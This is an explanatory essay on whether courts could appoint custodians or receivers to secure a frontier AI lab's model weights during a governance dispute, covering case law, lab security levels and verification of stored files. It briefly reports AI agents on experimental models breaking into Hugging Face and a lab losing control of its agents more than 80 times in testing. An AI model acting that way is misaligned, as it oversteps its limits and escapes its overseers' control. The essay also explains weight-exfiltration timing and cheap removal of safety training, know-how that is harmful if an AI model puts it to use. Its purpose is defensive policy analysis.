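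The trouble is in the grounds. The first is that stockholders are so divided that they have failed to elect new directors. The second is that the directors are so divided that the board can't act, this threatens the business with irreparable injury, and the stockholders can't end the division. (The third, an abandoned business, hardly applies to a lab worth fighting over.)

OpenAI's directors in 2023 were not divided in this sense, because they had the votes to fire Altman and did so. They also sat on the board of a charity, which had no stockholders who could apply for a custodian. OpenAI Group has stockholders today, but if its directors split evenly, the Foundation could end the deadlock by replacing some of them. At Anthropic, the chief executive breaks ties on the board. The design of both companies thus prevents most of the situations in which section 226 would help.

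A custodian's role can also be very limited. In Giuricich v. Emtrol, a 1982 case about a company with two equal blocs of stockholders, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder deadlock over electing directors was enough to justify appointing a custodian, without proof of irreparable harm. But it wanted the custodian to interfere as little as possible, and to step in only where the directors failed to agree. A custodian with a tie-breaking vote on the board would have no particular control over the weights.

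### TransPerfect

The TransPerfect dispute shows how much larger a custodian's role can become. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the company, which sells translation and legal support services, in 1992. Elting owned half of the shares, Shawe owned 49%, and his mother owned the remaining 1%. The two founders were the only directors, so neither could outvote the other.

Elting went to the Court of Chancery in 2014. After a six-day trial, Chancellor Andre Bouchard ruled in August 2015 that the stockholders and directors were both hopelessly deadlocked. The company was profitable and growing. Bouchard considered appointing a custodian as a tie-breaking third director, but Elting and Shawe were both in their forties, and the custodian might have had to settle their disputes for decades. Instead he ordered a custodian, the corporate lawyer Robert Pincus, to sell the company.

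Shawe appealed and lost in February 2017 by four votes to one. The majority of the Delaware Supreme Court relied on an exception in section 226. A custodian is to continue the business "except when the Court shall otherwise order", and the Chancellor had ordered otherwise. Justice Karen Valihura dissented because she did not think those words allowed a court to force the sale of a solvent company over a stockholder's objection. Her reading fits the section's purpose better, but the majority's is the law. Shawe won the auction, and when the sale closed in 2018, Elting received $385 million for her half. The two sides fought over the custodian's bills for years after that.

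The case confirms that a Delaware judge can put an outsider in charge of a healthy company and give that person almost any instruction. Bouchard told the custodian to sell the company, because the two owners could not work together and both could be paid out in money. That is worrying for a lab, since a payout would not settle a dispute over releasing a model. A stockholder applying under section 226 to protect a lab's weights would want the order to rule out a sale from the start, but could not be sure that a later judge would keep that restriction. Dutch courts can instead place the shares with an administrator for the length of the case.

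The same dispute also shows what people can do with files when they are losing a company. Bouchard found that Shawe had secretly had Elting's office hard drive copied and read thousands of her emails, many of them to and from her lawyers. When the court ordered Shawe to hand over his laptop for examination, he first deleted thousands of files from it. Bouchard made him pay Elting more than $7 million in legal costs, but that penalty came more than a year after the deletions.

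### Orders to keep things as they are

In most Delaware fights over control, the parties use section 225 of the General Corporation Law to ask the court to decide who the lawful directors and officers are. The court does not appoint anyone, but a status quo order forbids unusual company actions while the case is pending. Any stockholder or director can bring such a case, and so can an officer whose right to the job is in dispute. Altman could probably have used section 225 in 2023 to challenge his removal, though he would have needed an argument that the vote was invalid.

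Judges treat a status quo order much like a preliminary injunction. They ask whether it would prevent imminent irreparable harm, whether the applicant has a reasonable chance of winning, and which side would suffer more from a mistake. Often the two sides agree on the terms, since neither knows who will win and each wants to restrain the other. The people in charge typically keep running the business but must give notice before they sell major assets, issue shares or dismiss senior staff.

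The Court of Chancery can issue such an order within days, and it could forbid copying, deleting or releasing the weights. This is cheap and enough for many disputes. But the order works only if people obey it, and Shawe deleted his files while under a court order. A fired engineer who kept a copy of the weights may not even be a party to the lawsuit.

### Receivers pending judgment

A receiver takes property out of the parties' hands. California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court appoint one in disputes between people who share an interest in property that is "in danger of being lost, removed, or materially injured", a description that fits model weights well. The applicant must have a probable right to or interest in the property. A more general provision allows a receiver where one is necessary to preserve the property or rights of any party. Unless both sides consent in writing, the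 receiver can't be a party, a party's lawyer or anyone with an interest in the case. That would rule out a lab's main cloud supplier if it was involved in the dispute.

Courts have broad formal power to make such an appointment, but judges use it reluctantly. Federal courts in California consider whether the claim is valid and likely to succeed, whether there has been fraud, whether the property is in imminent danger, and whether something less drastic would work. Outside section 226, Delaware judges will appoint a receiver over a solvent company only for something like fraud, gross mismanagement or an imminent great loss that nothing else can prevent. Being wrong about AI safety would not count as gross mismanagement, and reasonable people could think either side of the 2023 dispute was wrong.

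It is also doubtful that a shareholder has the right kind of interest. Shares give their holder a claim on the company, and the company owns the weights, so a shareholder would normally have to sue on the company's behalf. One corporate entity suing another would have the most straightforward case, for example the OpenAI Foundation suing OpenAI Group over models it believed the Group was about to give away.

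A federal receiver can take control of property in other court districts, but must file copies of the complaint and the order in each district within ten days of being appointed. A receiver who misses a district loses control over the property there. The filing is easy for buildings and bank accounts, but awkward for a lab with machines in several states. The lab may not know on the first day which data centres hold copies of its weights, and its cloud supplier may move them.

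### When a charity controls the lab

Much of this reluctance doesn't extend to charities, because the people who run them hold the assets for the public. The public can't sell its interest or sue for money, as a shareholder usually can, so the state attorney general sues on its behalf.

California courts have removed charity directors and appointed receivers at the attorney general's request. In the Wounded Warriors Support Group case of 2018, the court did both after a jury found against the non-profits. When the head of the J. Paul Getty Trust, a wealthy arts foundation, misused its money, the attorney general took the milder step of installing an independent monitor. Courts can refuse even a monitor. New York's attorney general asked for one over the finances of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, after winning a jury verdict against it in 2024, but the judge refused,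 partly because of the cost and the intrusion into a political organisation.

It is disputed whether California's attorney general has the same power over a charity incorporated in Delaware. The San Francisco Foundation, a grant-making charity, argued that he does in a petition to him about OpenAI's plans to restructure. It pointed out that OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California, has its main offices there and has little contact with Delaware. It cited Lidow v. Superior Court, a 2012 case in which a California appeal court applied California law to the removal of a Delaware company's chief executive, who alleged that the board had punished him for raising concerns about wrongdoing. In a letter to the attorney general in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had broken any charitable trust and that "sweeping relief" would be appropriate. The attorneys general of both states later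 approved a revised restructuring, so no court had to settle the point.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft is the only major lawsuit so far to raise the idea of a receiver over a leading AI lab, and it did so only in passing. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, accused the defendants of turning a charity into a money-making business.

On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before the trial, his lawyers filed a new list of what he wanted from the judge if he won. In Musk's *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), they argued that courts have wide powers when charity trustees betray the public, and gave "appointment of a receiver" as one example, citing Wounded Warriors. They also cited the Getty monitor. Then they set out five requests, and a receiver was not among them:

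1. a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments, with future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals that touched on those commitments subject to the court's continuing authority;
2. the removal of Altman from the charity's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company;
3. the surrender to the charity of the two men's shares and other personal gains;
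4. the return to the charity of everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's;
5. the reversal of the for-profit restructuring.

The first request comes closest to a custodian, since a judge would have had a say over model releases for as long as OpenAI existed. But OpenAI would have kept the weights, and the judge would have relied on the threat of contempt. All five requests, like the receiver in Wounded Warriors, were remedies for after a verdict, so they are weak precedents for taking control of a lab before anyone has proved a claim.

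In November 2024, Musk asked the court to block the first version of the restructuring while the case went on, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. He did not try to stop the revised version, which closed in October 2025.

OpenAI (2026) replied to the new list on 10 April. It mainly complained that the change was unfair, because until that week Musk had asked only for more than $100 billion for himself from the charity, and both sides had prepared for trial on that basis. But some of its objections would apply to anyone who wanted a court to take over a lab. It argued that a court could not workably judge future business decisions one by one, indefinitely, and that doing so would displace the two attorneys general. And under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director,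 and Musk had left the board years before. OpenAI noted that the attorney general had brought both of the removal cases Musk relied on.

The objection about endless supervision is a good one against Musk's first request, but it is weaker against a custodian whose job ends with the lawsuit. The objection about who may sue is harder to overcome. It means a donor, a worried employee or a former founder probably can't start the process at a charity, however strong the evidence.

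Gonzalez Rogers never had to rule on the remedies, although Swift and Miller (2026) reported on 17 April, in *As OpenAI trial looms, Musk's new proposed remedies draw US judge's skepticism*, that she doubted whether Musk could pursue the new ones. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. The case therefore leaves open whether a court could put a receiver over a lab that breaks a charitable trust.

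The dispute between Musk and OpenAI is not entirely over. Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal within days of OpenAI's win (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, 2026), and his antitrust claims had not yet gone to trial. On 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate those claims and any others without a final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Proctor is the only outsider a court has appointed in the dispute, and as a mediator he has no power over anyone's property.

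### What California is asking for

California's attorney general, who would not face Musk's problem with standing, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over how OpenAI tests its models. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack lasting about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders that OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and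 the surrender of profits from the violations.

The penalties may not amount to much for a company of this size. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI misled about safety. Either way, the orders to change how OpenAI works matter more. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has found.

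Press accounts of the suit mention no receiver or custodian. The state could still ask for one without finding a new legal basis, because section 17203 of the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, "including the appointment of a receiver". Allegations in the complaint could help justify the request. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An officer of the court with access to OpenAI's systems would not have to rely on the company's replies.

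A judge would probably want to see OpenAI disobey an injunction before appointing a custodian. OpenAI has functioning management that can carry out orders, and it says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. A monitor with engineers on staff would deal with most of what the complaint describes and leave the weights where they are.

Private groups have also started to use the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed the same month, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over similar incidents. Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. If they show this, they too can ask for anything section 17203 allows.

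### Bankruptcy, and why it leads to a sale

The American officer most like a provisional liquidator is the interim trustee in bankruptcy. Creditors can file a petition to force a company into Chapter 7, the liquidation chapter of the Bankruptcy Code. Before deciding the petition, the court can order the appointment of an interim trustee to take possession of the company's property and run its business, if this is necessary to preserve the property or prevent loss.

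Bankruptcy's conditions make it a poor tool for a governance dispute. Forcing a company into bankruptcy normally takes three creditors with undisputed claims totaling about $21,000, and the company must generally be failing to pay its debts on time. The company gets notice and a hearing, and it can recover its property by posting a bond. Creditors can't force a charity into bankruptcy, so they couldn't use this route against the OpenAI Foundation. A lab's own board could file voluntarily without the lab being insolvent, but judges dismiss cases that companies file for tactical reasons. In 2021, a Texas judge dismissed the NRA's case after finding that the group, which was solvent, had filed to gain an advantage over New York's attorney general.

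Bankruptcy still matters when designing a custodianship, because appointing a custodian can lead to it. If a court puts a receiver in charge of a company's property, creditors have 120 days to use the appointment as a ground for forcing the company into bankruptcy, even if it is paying its bills. The receiver would then normally have to hand the property to the bankruptcy trustee. A cloud supplier worried about a long contract might want to join the bankruptcy petition, but it would need a bill that was already due or otherwise certain.

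A trustee in Chapter 7 has a duty to "collect and reduce to money the property of the estate". Chapter 11 is meant for companies that hope to survive, and the existing managers usually stay in control. But many Chapter 11 cases also end in a sale. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets outside its ordinary business with the court's approval, often by auction and within a few months.

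Character.AI, which lets users talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Less than two months after the announcement, a buyer won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million. The sale still needed court approval when the company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

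The attorneys general of 42 states and territories objected because users' conversations would be among the assets for sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). People tell AI companions very private things, and many of the users were young. According to the company's announcement, user data will go to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

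The attorneys general could rely on a provision of the Bankruptcy Code. If a sale of personal information would violate a company's privacy policy for its customers, an independent ombudsman must have a chance to advise on the risk to privacy, and the judge must then consider the facts of the sale before approving it. The Code has no such procedure for model weights. Someone who thought the highest bidder for a lab could not keep a dangerous model secure would have to raise an ordinary objection, in a court whose main concern is how much the creditors will get.

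## Can a custodian gain sole possession of model weights?

A custodian could take control of every copy of the weights that a lab knows about and make it much harder for anyone to take another. But however the order is worded, nobody could prove to the court that no other copy exists.

A custodian who locks everyone else out of a lab's servers may still not have the only copy of the model weights. An engineer could have copied the file the night before, and the custodian would find nothing missing because copying leaves the original in place. Physical goods are easier to secure. When a provisional liquidator changes the locks on a warehouse, the people outside lose the goods in it, and the liquidator can find out what was removed earlier by checking the shelves against the stock list.

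### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can copy the weights in about 27 minutes. A home connection that uploads 100 million bits a second would need about 44 hours.

Real transfers run somewhat slower, but a thief can also shrink the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, the research institute RAND (2024) points out that models still work decently when each weight takes up only four bits. The example model would then take up 500 gigabytes and could be copied in under seven minutes. Stealing part of a model may also be enough, because many large models consist of partly separate sections, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might already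 provide dangerous capabilities.

The English court in Twinwin acted within a day, but a 10-gigabit link can carry 54 full copies of the example model in that time.

The size of the file helps the defence a little, because two terabytes leaving a network is easy to notice. It only helps if someone is watching the network and has the authority to stop the transfer.

Leading models have leaked before, and RAND cites one clear example and one debatable one. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Both leaks apparently came through outsiders who had received a copy legitimately, so locking down the developer's servers would not have stopped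 either one.

Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that after a leak, the developer can no longer monitor the model, limit its use, update its safeguards or retire it. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with less than $200 of compute.

### Where the copies are

A lab needs several copies of a model to do its normal work, and the custodian would have to find all of them.

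| Place | Why copies are there | Why they are hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | It holds the finished weights and the checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training in case of a crash | A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the final model |
| Research machines | Staff test and modify models | Modified versions have different names and contents |
| Serving machines | They answer customers' requests | Chips can compute only on decrypted weights, and a popular model runs on many machines at once |
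| Backups | They protect against accidents | They may be in another region, with different administrators |
| Cloud partners | Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other labs' models | The partner's employees run the machines |
| Staff with access | Their work requires it | Someone may have kept a copy at home |

The research machines may be the hardest for a custodian to secure. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected labs to move them into data centres.

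Even a complete set of copies would not give the custodian everything of value. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. Engineers who left with this knowledge could train a similar model elsewhere if they had the compute, and the custodian's hold on the old weights would not slow them down much.

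### The first hours

The custodian should restrict outbound data before listing the copies of the weights, because an inventory could take days and making another copy takes half an hour.

At a lab that rents its machines, the cloud supplier could impose this restriction without help from the lab's staff. The supplier would have to agree or be bound by the order. Someone who understands the network must set up the restriction so that it stops bulk transfers out of storage but still lets answers reach customers. A general internet shutdown is quicker and might be justified for an hour or two if the custodian has reason to think that someone is copying the weights.

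The custodian should secure the logs next, because the people under suspicion may also administer the logging system. RAND recommends recording all sensitive interactions with the weights in a system where people can add entries but can't edit them. The custodian should save the existing logs and send new entries to an account that neither faction controls. Backups need protection too. Large cloud providers offer a storage setting that stops anyone, including the account's administrators, from deleting a file before a set date. This protects the weights from spiteful deletion without creating another copy.

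Then the custodian has to change the credentials. Staff passwords are the easy part. Programs at a lab also log in to one another with their own keys, and changing one carelessly can cut off paying customers. Nobody may have a full list of these keys. (Missing credentials also hampered the outsiders who took over the crypto exchange FTX in 2022.)

Unauthorized access to a lab's models can go unnoticed. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which contained it within 90 minutes and closed it the same day. The contractors could use the models but did not take any weights. A custodian should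 also expect finding such a route to take much longer than closing it.

The inventory would combine questions to staff with records that don't depend on their honesty, such as storage listings, transfer logs and cloud bills. For each copy, the custodian should note the location, who can read it and a digital fingerprint of the file. Deleting surplus copies would leave fewer targets, but a deletion can't be undone, and an odd-looking file may turn out to be the only copy of a model that one side cares about. It would be safer to verify at least two copies in separate places and ask the court before deleting any others.

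Custodians can't do this work alone, and every engineer they bring in is another person with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, a custodian who arrives with a team of 20 could make the lab noticeably less secure, at least until some of the lab's own staff lose their access.

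### Security levels

How much of this a custodian would have to improvise depends on the lab's existing security. Most discussions of lab security use the five levels RAND proposed in 2024.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure that matters to a custodian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, though untracked copies may exist inside the network |
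| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A few central storage places, with staff unable to simply make another copy |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outbound data built into the hardware |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

A governance dispute is mainly a level 3 problem, because the likely thief already has a login. At level 2, the custodian would first look for untracked copies of the weights.

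RAND's suggestions for limiting outbound data could help a custodian a great deal. One is a server that accepts any code from authorised staff but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out even the four-bit version of the example model would take about 143 years. RAND also describes a looser version, with a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and perhaps 50 accounts. A single researcher would need more than 40 years to take the four-bit model, but all 50 together could do it in ten months. That would leave time for a lawsuit, but a custodian does have to worry about an organised faction pooling its quotas this way.

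RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would ruin legitimate research. The limits suit storage and research machines better than those that serve customers, since a busy public service sends out far more than 400 kilobytes of text an hour.

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the labs, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of an already isolated network. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop theft even if every other measure fails, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Two people must approve critical operations.

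A lab built this way would be much easier to freeze, because the custodian could guard a few buildings and drives. But it might also be harder to take over. Staff with the highest access go through long vetting, which a custodian appointed on a day's notice would not have completed. RAND's level 5 also rules out any backup method for recovering encryption keys, so if the people with the keys refused to cooperate, the custodian could be guarding weights that only those people can decrypt.

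Hardware may eventually do some of the custodian's job. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes hardware-enforced protection as one proposed answer to weight theft by the strongest attackers, which it ranks among the hardest problems in AI security. Weights would stay encrypted everywhere except inside approved chips. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the chips on sale. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for locking weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so no court should rely on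 the standard yet.

### What labs say they meet

Most large developers have published policies on weight security, but these mainly set targets. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), an overview by the evaluation group METR, covered twelve companies, eleven of which had commitments on weight security. Google DeepMind is the most explicit about RAND's levels. It recommends level 2 for most of its danger thresholds, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it, but says the whole field would have to adopt level 4. Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for its high-risk models. OpenAI lists practices such as access management and auditing.

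Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps the company's existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it can't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends that the industry adopt controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Few companies have acknowledged in writing that their own chief executive may be a threat to the models. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Those logs would be among the things a custodian most wanted from the company.

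On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on outside security assessments of the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both labs at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, and an outside review could rate a lab's security too high or too low.

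Faisal writes that in an August risk report, Anthropic described "sophisticated insiders" and state hackers who use previously unknown flaws as outside the scope of its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer has security at that level. A 2025 version of its policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Ordinary employees were in scope. The safeguards were therefore not designed to stop the engineers and administrators who could most easily take a model with them in a governance dispute.

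Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2027, the act requires large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A court could reasonably expect a custodian to meet the same standard.

### What a custodian could prove

When a judge asks the custodian whether the weights are safe, the answer depends on whether "safe" means that a copy still exists, that nobody has changed it, or that nobody else has one.

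The easiest thing to show is that a file is unaltered. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The custodian can compute the hash on the first day and lodge it with the court. Anyone with access to the file can recompute the hash months later and check that it matches.

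Comparing hashes reveals only changes made after the first hash was taken. If a faction swapped in a retrained model the night before, the custodian would preserve the wrong file. To guard against this, the custodian should look for an older hash in the lab's release records, or rerun old test questions on the model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

Showing that a copy still exists takes a little more work, because a storage company could delete the file and keep the 64 characters. The custodian has to ask for something that nobody can produce without the file. While they have access to it, they can pick secret random numbers, attach each one separately to the file, and record the resulting hashes. Later they send one of the numbers to the storage company and ask for the hash. The company can't compute it in advance because it doesn't know the number. Each number works only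 once, and every check requires reading all 2 terabytes.

In 2007 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski described a method that takes less work, called a proof of retrievability. The owner first adds redundant data to the file, then tests random blocks of it. If the storage company has lost 1% of the blocks, each random test has a 99% chance of missing the damage, but the chance that 460 tests all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 460, or about 1%. The number of tests doesn't grow with the size of the file. The tests might miss a loss much smaller than 1%, but the redundant data can repair it.

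Such checks would let a custodian leave the weights where they are and still confirm to the court every week that they exist. They would also make existing promises easier to verify. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement. The reason it describes as most speculative is that the models' own welfare might matter. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

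Outsiders currently have to take Anthropic's word that it still has the files. Regular retention proofs could let them check, if an auditor first confirmed that the registered file was the model rather than filler data. Two gaps in the commitment also matter in a dispute. It doesn't cover experimental models that never reached significant use, which may include the most dangerous ones, and it lasts only as long as the company, so it could lapse if the company is wound up. The commitment also gives a custodian more to guard, because Anthropic keeps the files of retired models.

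No comparable method can show that nobody else has a copy. If an engineer has one on a drive at home, the official copy still passes every test, because copying did not change it. The engineer can answer the custodian's questions and hand over a work computer for examination just as someone without a copy would. Because having an extra file never forces anyone to behave differently, no test can distinguish people who have a copy from people who don't.

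Searching other computers for the hash doesn't solve the problem either, because a four-bit version or an encrypted copy of the model has a different hash.

One can prove the narrower claim that a particular machine no longer holds a file. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed filling a small device's entire memory with random data and then having the device send it back. If the device returns all of the data, it had no room left for anything else. This works if the checker knows how much memory the machine has and can rule out help from another machine. The method could be useful for wiping a returned laptop, but not a drive the custodian doesn't know about.

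A custodian would have to rely on ordinary evidence that no other copies exist. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures and confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. A custodian could collect similar statements from everyone who had access to the weights. Network logs showing no large transfer since the end of training would be stronger evidence, but the lab would need to have kept those logs from before the dispute began. Encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several people would make later copies of the encrypted file useless to a thief, but would not affect a readable copy taken earlier.

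### Property, secret or licensed material

Courts usually give receivers and liquidators power over "property", and it isn't obvious that weights are property.

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things that someone can physically possess, such as a lorry, and rights that someone can enforce in court, such as a debt. A computer file fits neither category. In Your Response v Datateam (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to give it up until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal held that the company had no right to keep the database as security, because nobody can possess an intangible thing in the legal sense. On that reasoning, a custodian could take possession of a lab's drives but not of the weights on them.

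The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law in December 2025, removed one obstacle by allowing something to be personal property even if it fits neither of the old categories. Parliament left judges to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, was thinking mainly of crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. It doubted that ordinary digital files would qualify, since one person's use of a file doesn't stop anyone else from using a copy. Model weights have the same problem. However, New Zealand's Supreme Court treated digital files as property in a 2015 criminal case about copied security-camera footage.

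English courts can sometimes decide who is entitled to information without deciding whether it is property. In Fairstar v Adkins (2013), a company wanted business emails that were on its former chief executive's own computer. The Court of Appeal held that the company was entitled to them because he had been its agent, and did not decide whether anyone owned their contents. A court could use the same reasoning against a dismissed executive who has a copy of the weights. English law also protects confidential information without treating it as property.

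In American bankruptcy, the estate includes nearly every legal or equitable interest the company has when the case begins. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property covers trade secrets and copyrighted works, but only as far as other law protects them. Weights kept secret should therefore count as intellectual property. Copyright protection is less certain, because American courts require a human author and an automated process sets the weights. The firm found virtually no bankruptcy cases that settle these questions, and the 2025 bankruptcy of the AI company Builder.ai was mostly about alleged fraud.

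Trade secret protection lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A custodian who handles the weights carelessly could therefore destroy both their secrecy and the winning party's trade secret rights.

Licences for components that the lab doesn't own can also limit what a custodian may do with the weights. If the lab goes bankrupt and such a licence is non-exclusive, the licensor may be able to stop the lab from transferring it. In some federal circuits, the lab can't keep the licence without the licensor's consent, even if it doesn't plan to transfer it. Morgan Lewis lists the circuits that contain Delaware and California among these. A large lab would most likely file for bankruptcy in one of those two states.

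The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is the most useful American law for dealing with a copy that has already left the lab. In extraordinary circumstances, the owner of a secret can ask a federal judge to have it seized without warning the person who has it. The court takes custody of the seized material and must hold a hearing within seven days. Until the hearing, storage devices must stay off all networks unless both sides agree otherwise. The judge can also appoint an expert to find and isolate the secret. This is close to a court-run custodianship, but only for stolen files. The applicant must describe what to seize and, as far as is reasonable, where it is, so the procedure cannot help with a copy that nobody knows about. Only the owner can apply, and in a governance dispute each faction may claim to speak for the owner.

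A judge who appoints a custodian can avoid much of this uncertainty by specifying what the order covers instead of relying on the word "property". The order could list the known files by hash, along with the devices, accounts and keys that give access to them. It could also forbid the parties and their staff from copying, running or disclosing any version of the model, including compressed and modified ones, wherever it is stored.

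## What would preserving the status quo mean for a lab that is still running?

A judge can list a lab's files by hash and forbid everyone to copy them, but the lab keeps changing under the order. Customers send requests, training runs save new files, and cloud bills fall due. In most governance disputes, the fairest reading of "status quo" is that existing services continue while nobody trains or releases anything new. This arrangement would still waste much of a large lab's compute, and it would protect outsiders only if the custodian could also fix security holes and switch off dangerous systems.

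A judge could freeze more or less of the lab's activity. Under a file freeze, nobody may copy or delete the weights, but the lab otherwise operates as before. An operating freeze lets existing services continue but bars new training and new releases. A total freeze also stops existing services.

### Freezing only the files

Freezing the weight files would place little burden on the lab, but a literal ban on copying them would break the service. A machine must copy the weights from storage into its chips' memory before it can answer customers, so under a ban each machine would stop serving them the next time it restarted. The order would have to allow copies between listed machines and forbid them everywhere else.

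The ban on deletion is easier to comply with. If the example model with a trillion parameters is still in training, a checkpoint that lets the run resume takes up about 14 terabytes, because it also holds a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight. A lab that saved a checkpoint every hour and deleted none would add 336 terabytes a day, which a large lab could sustain for some weeks.

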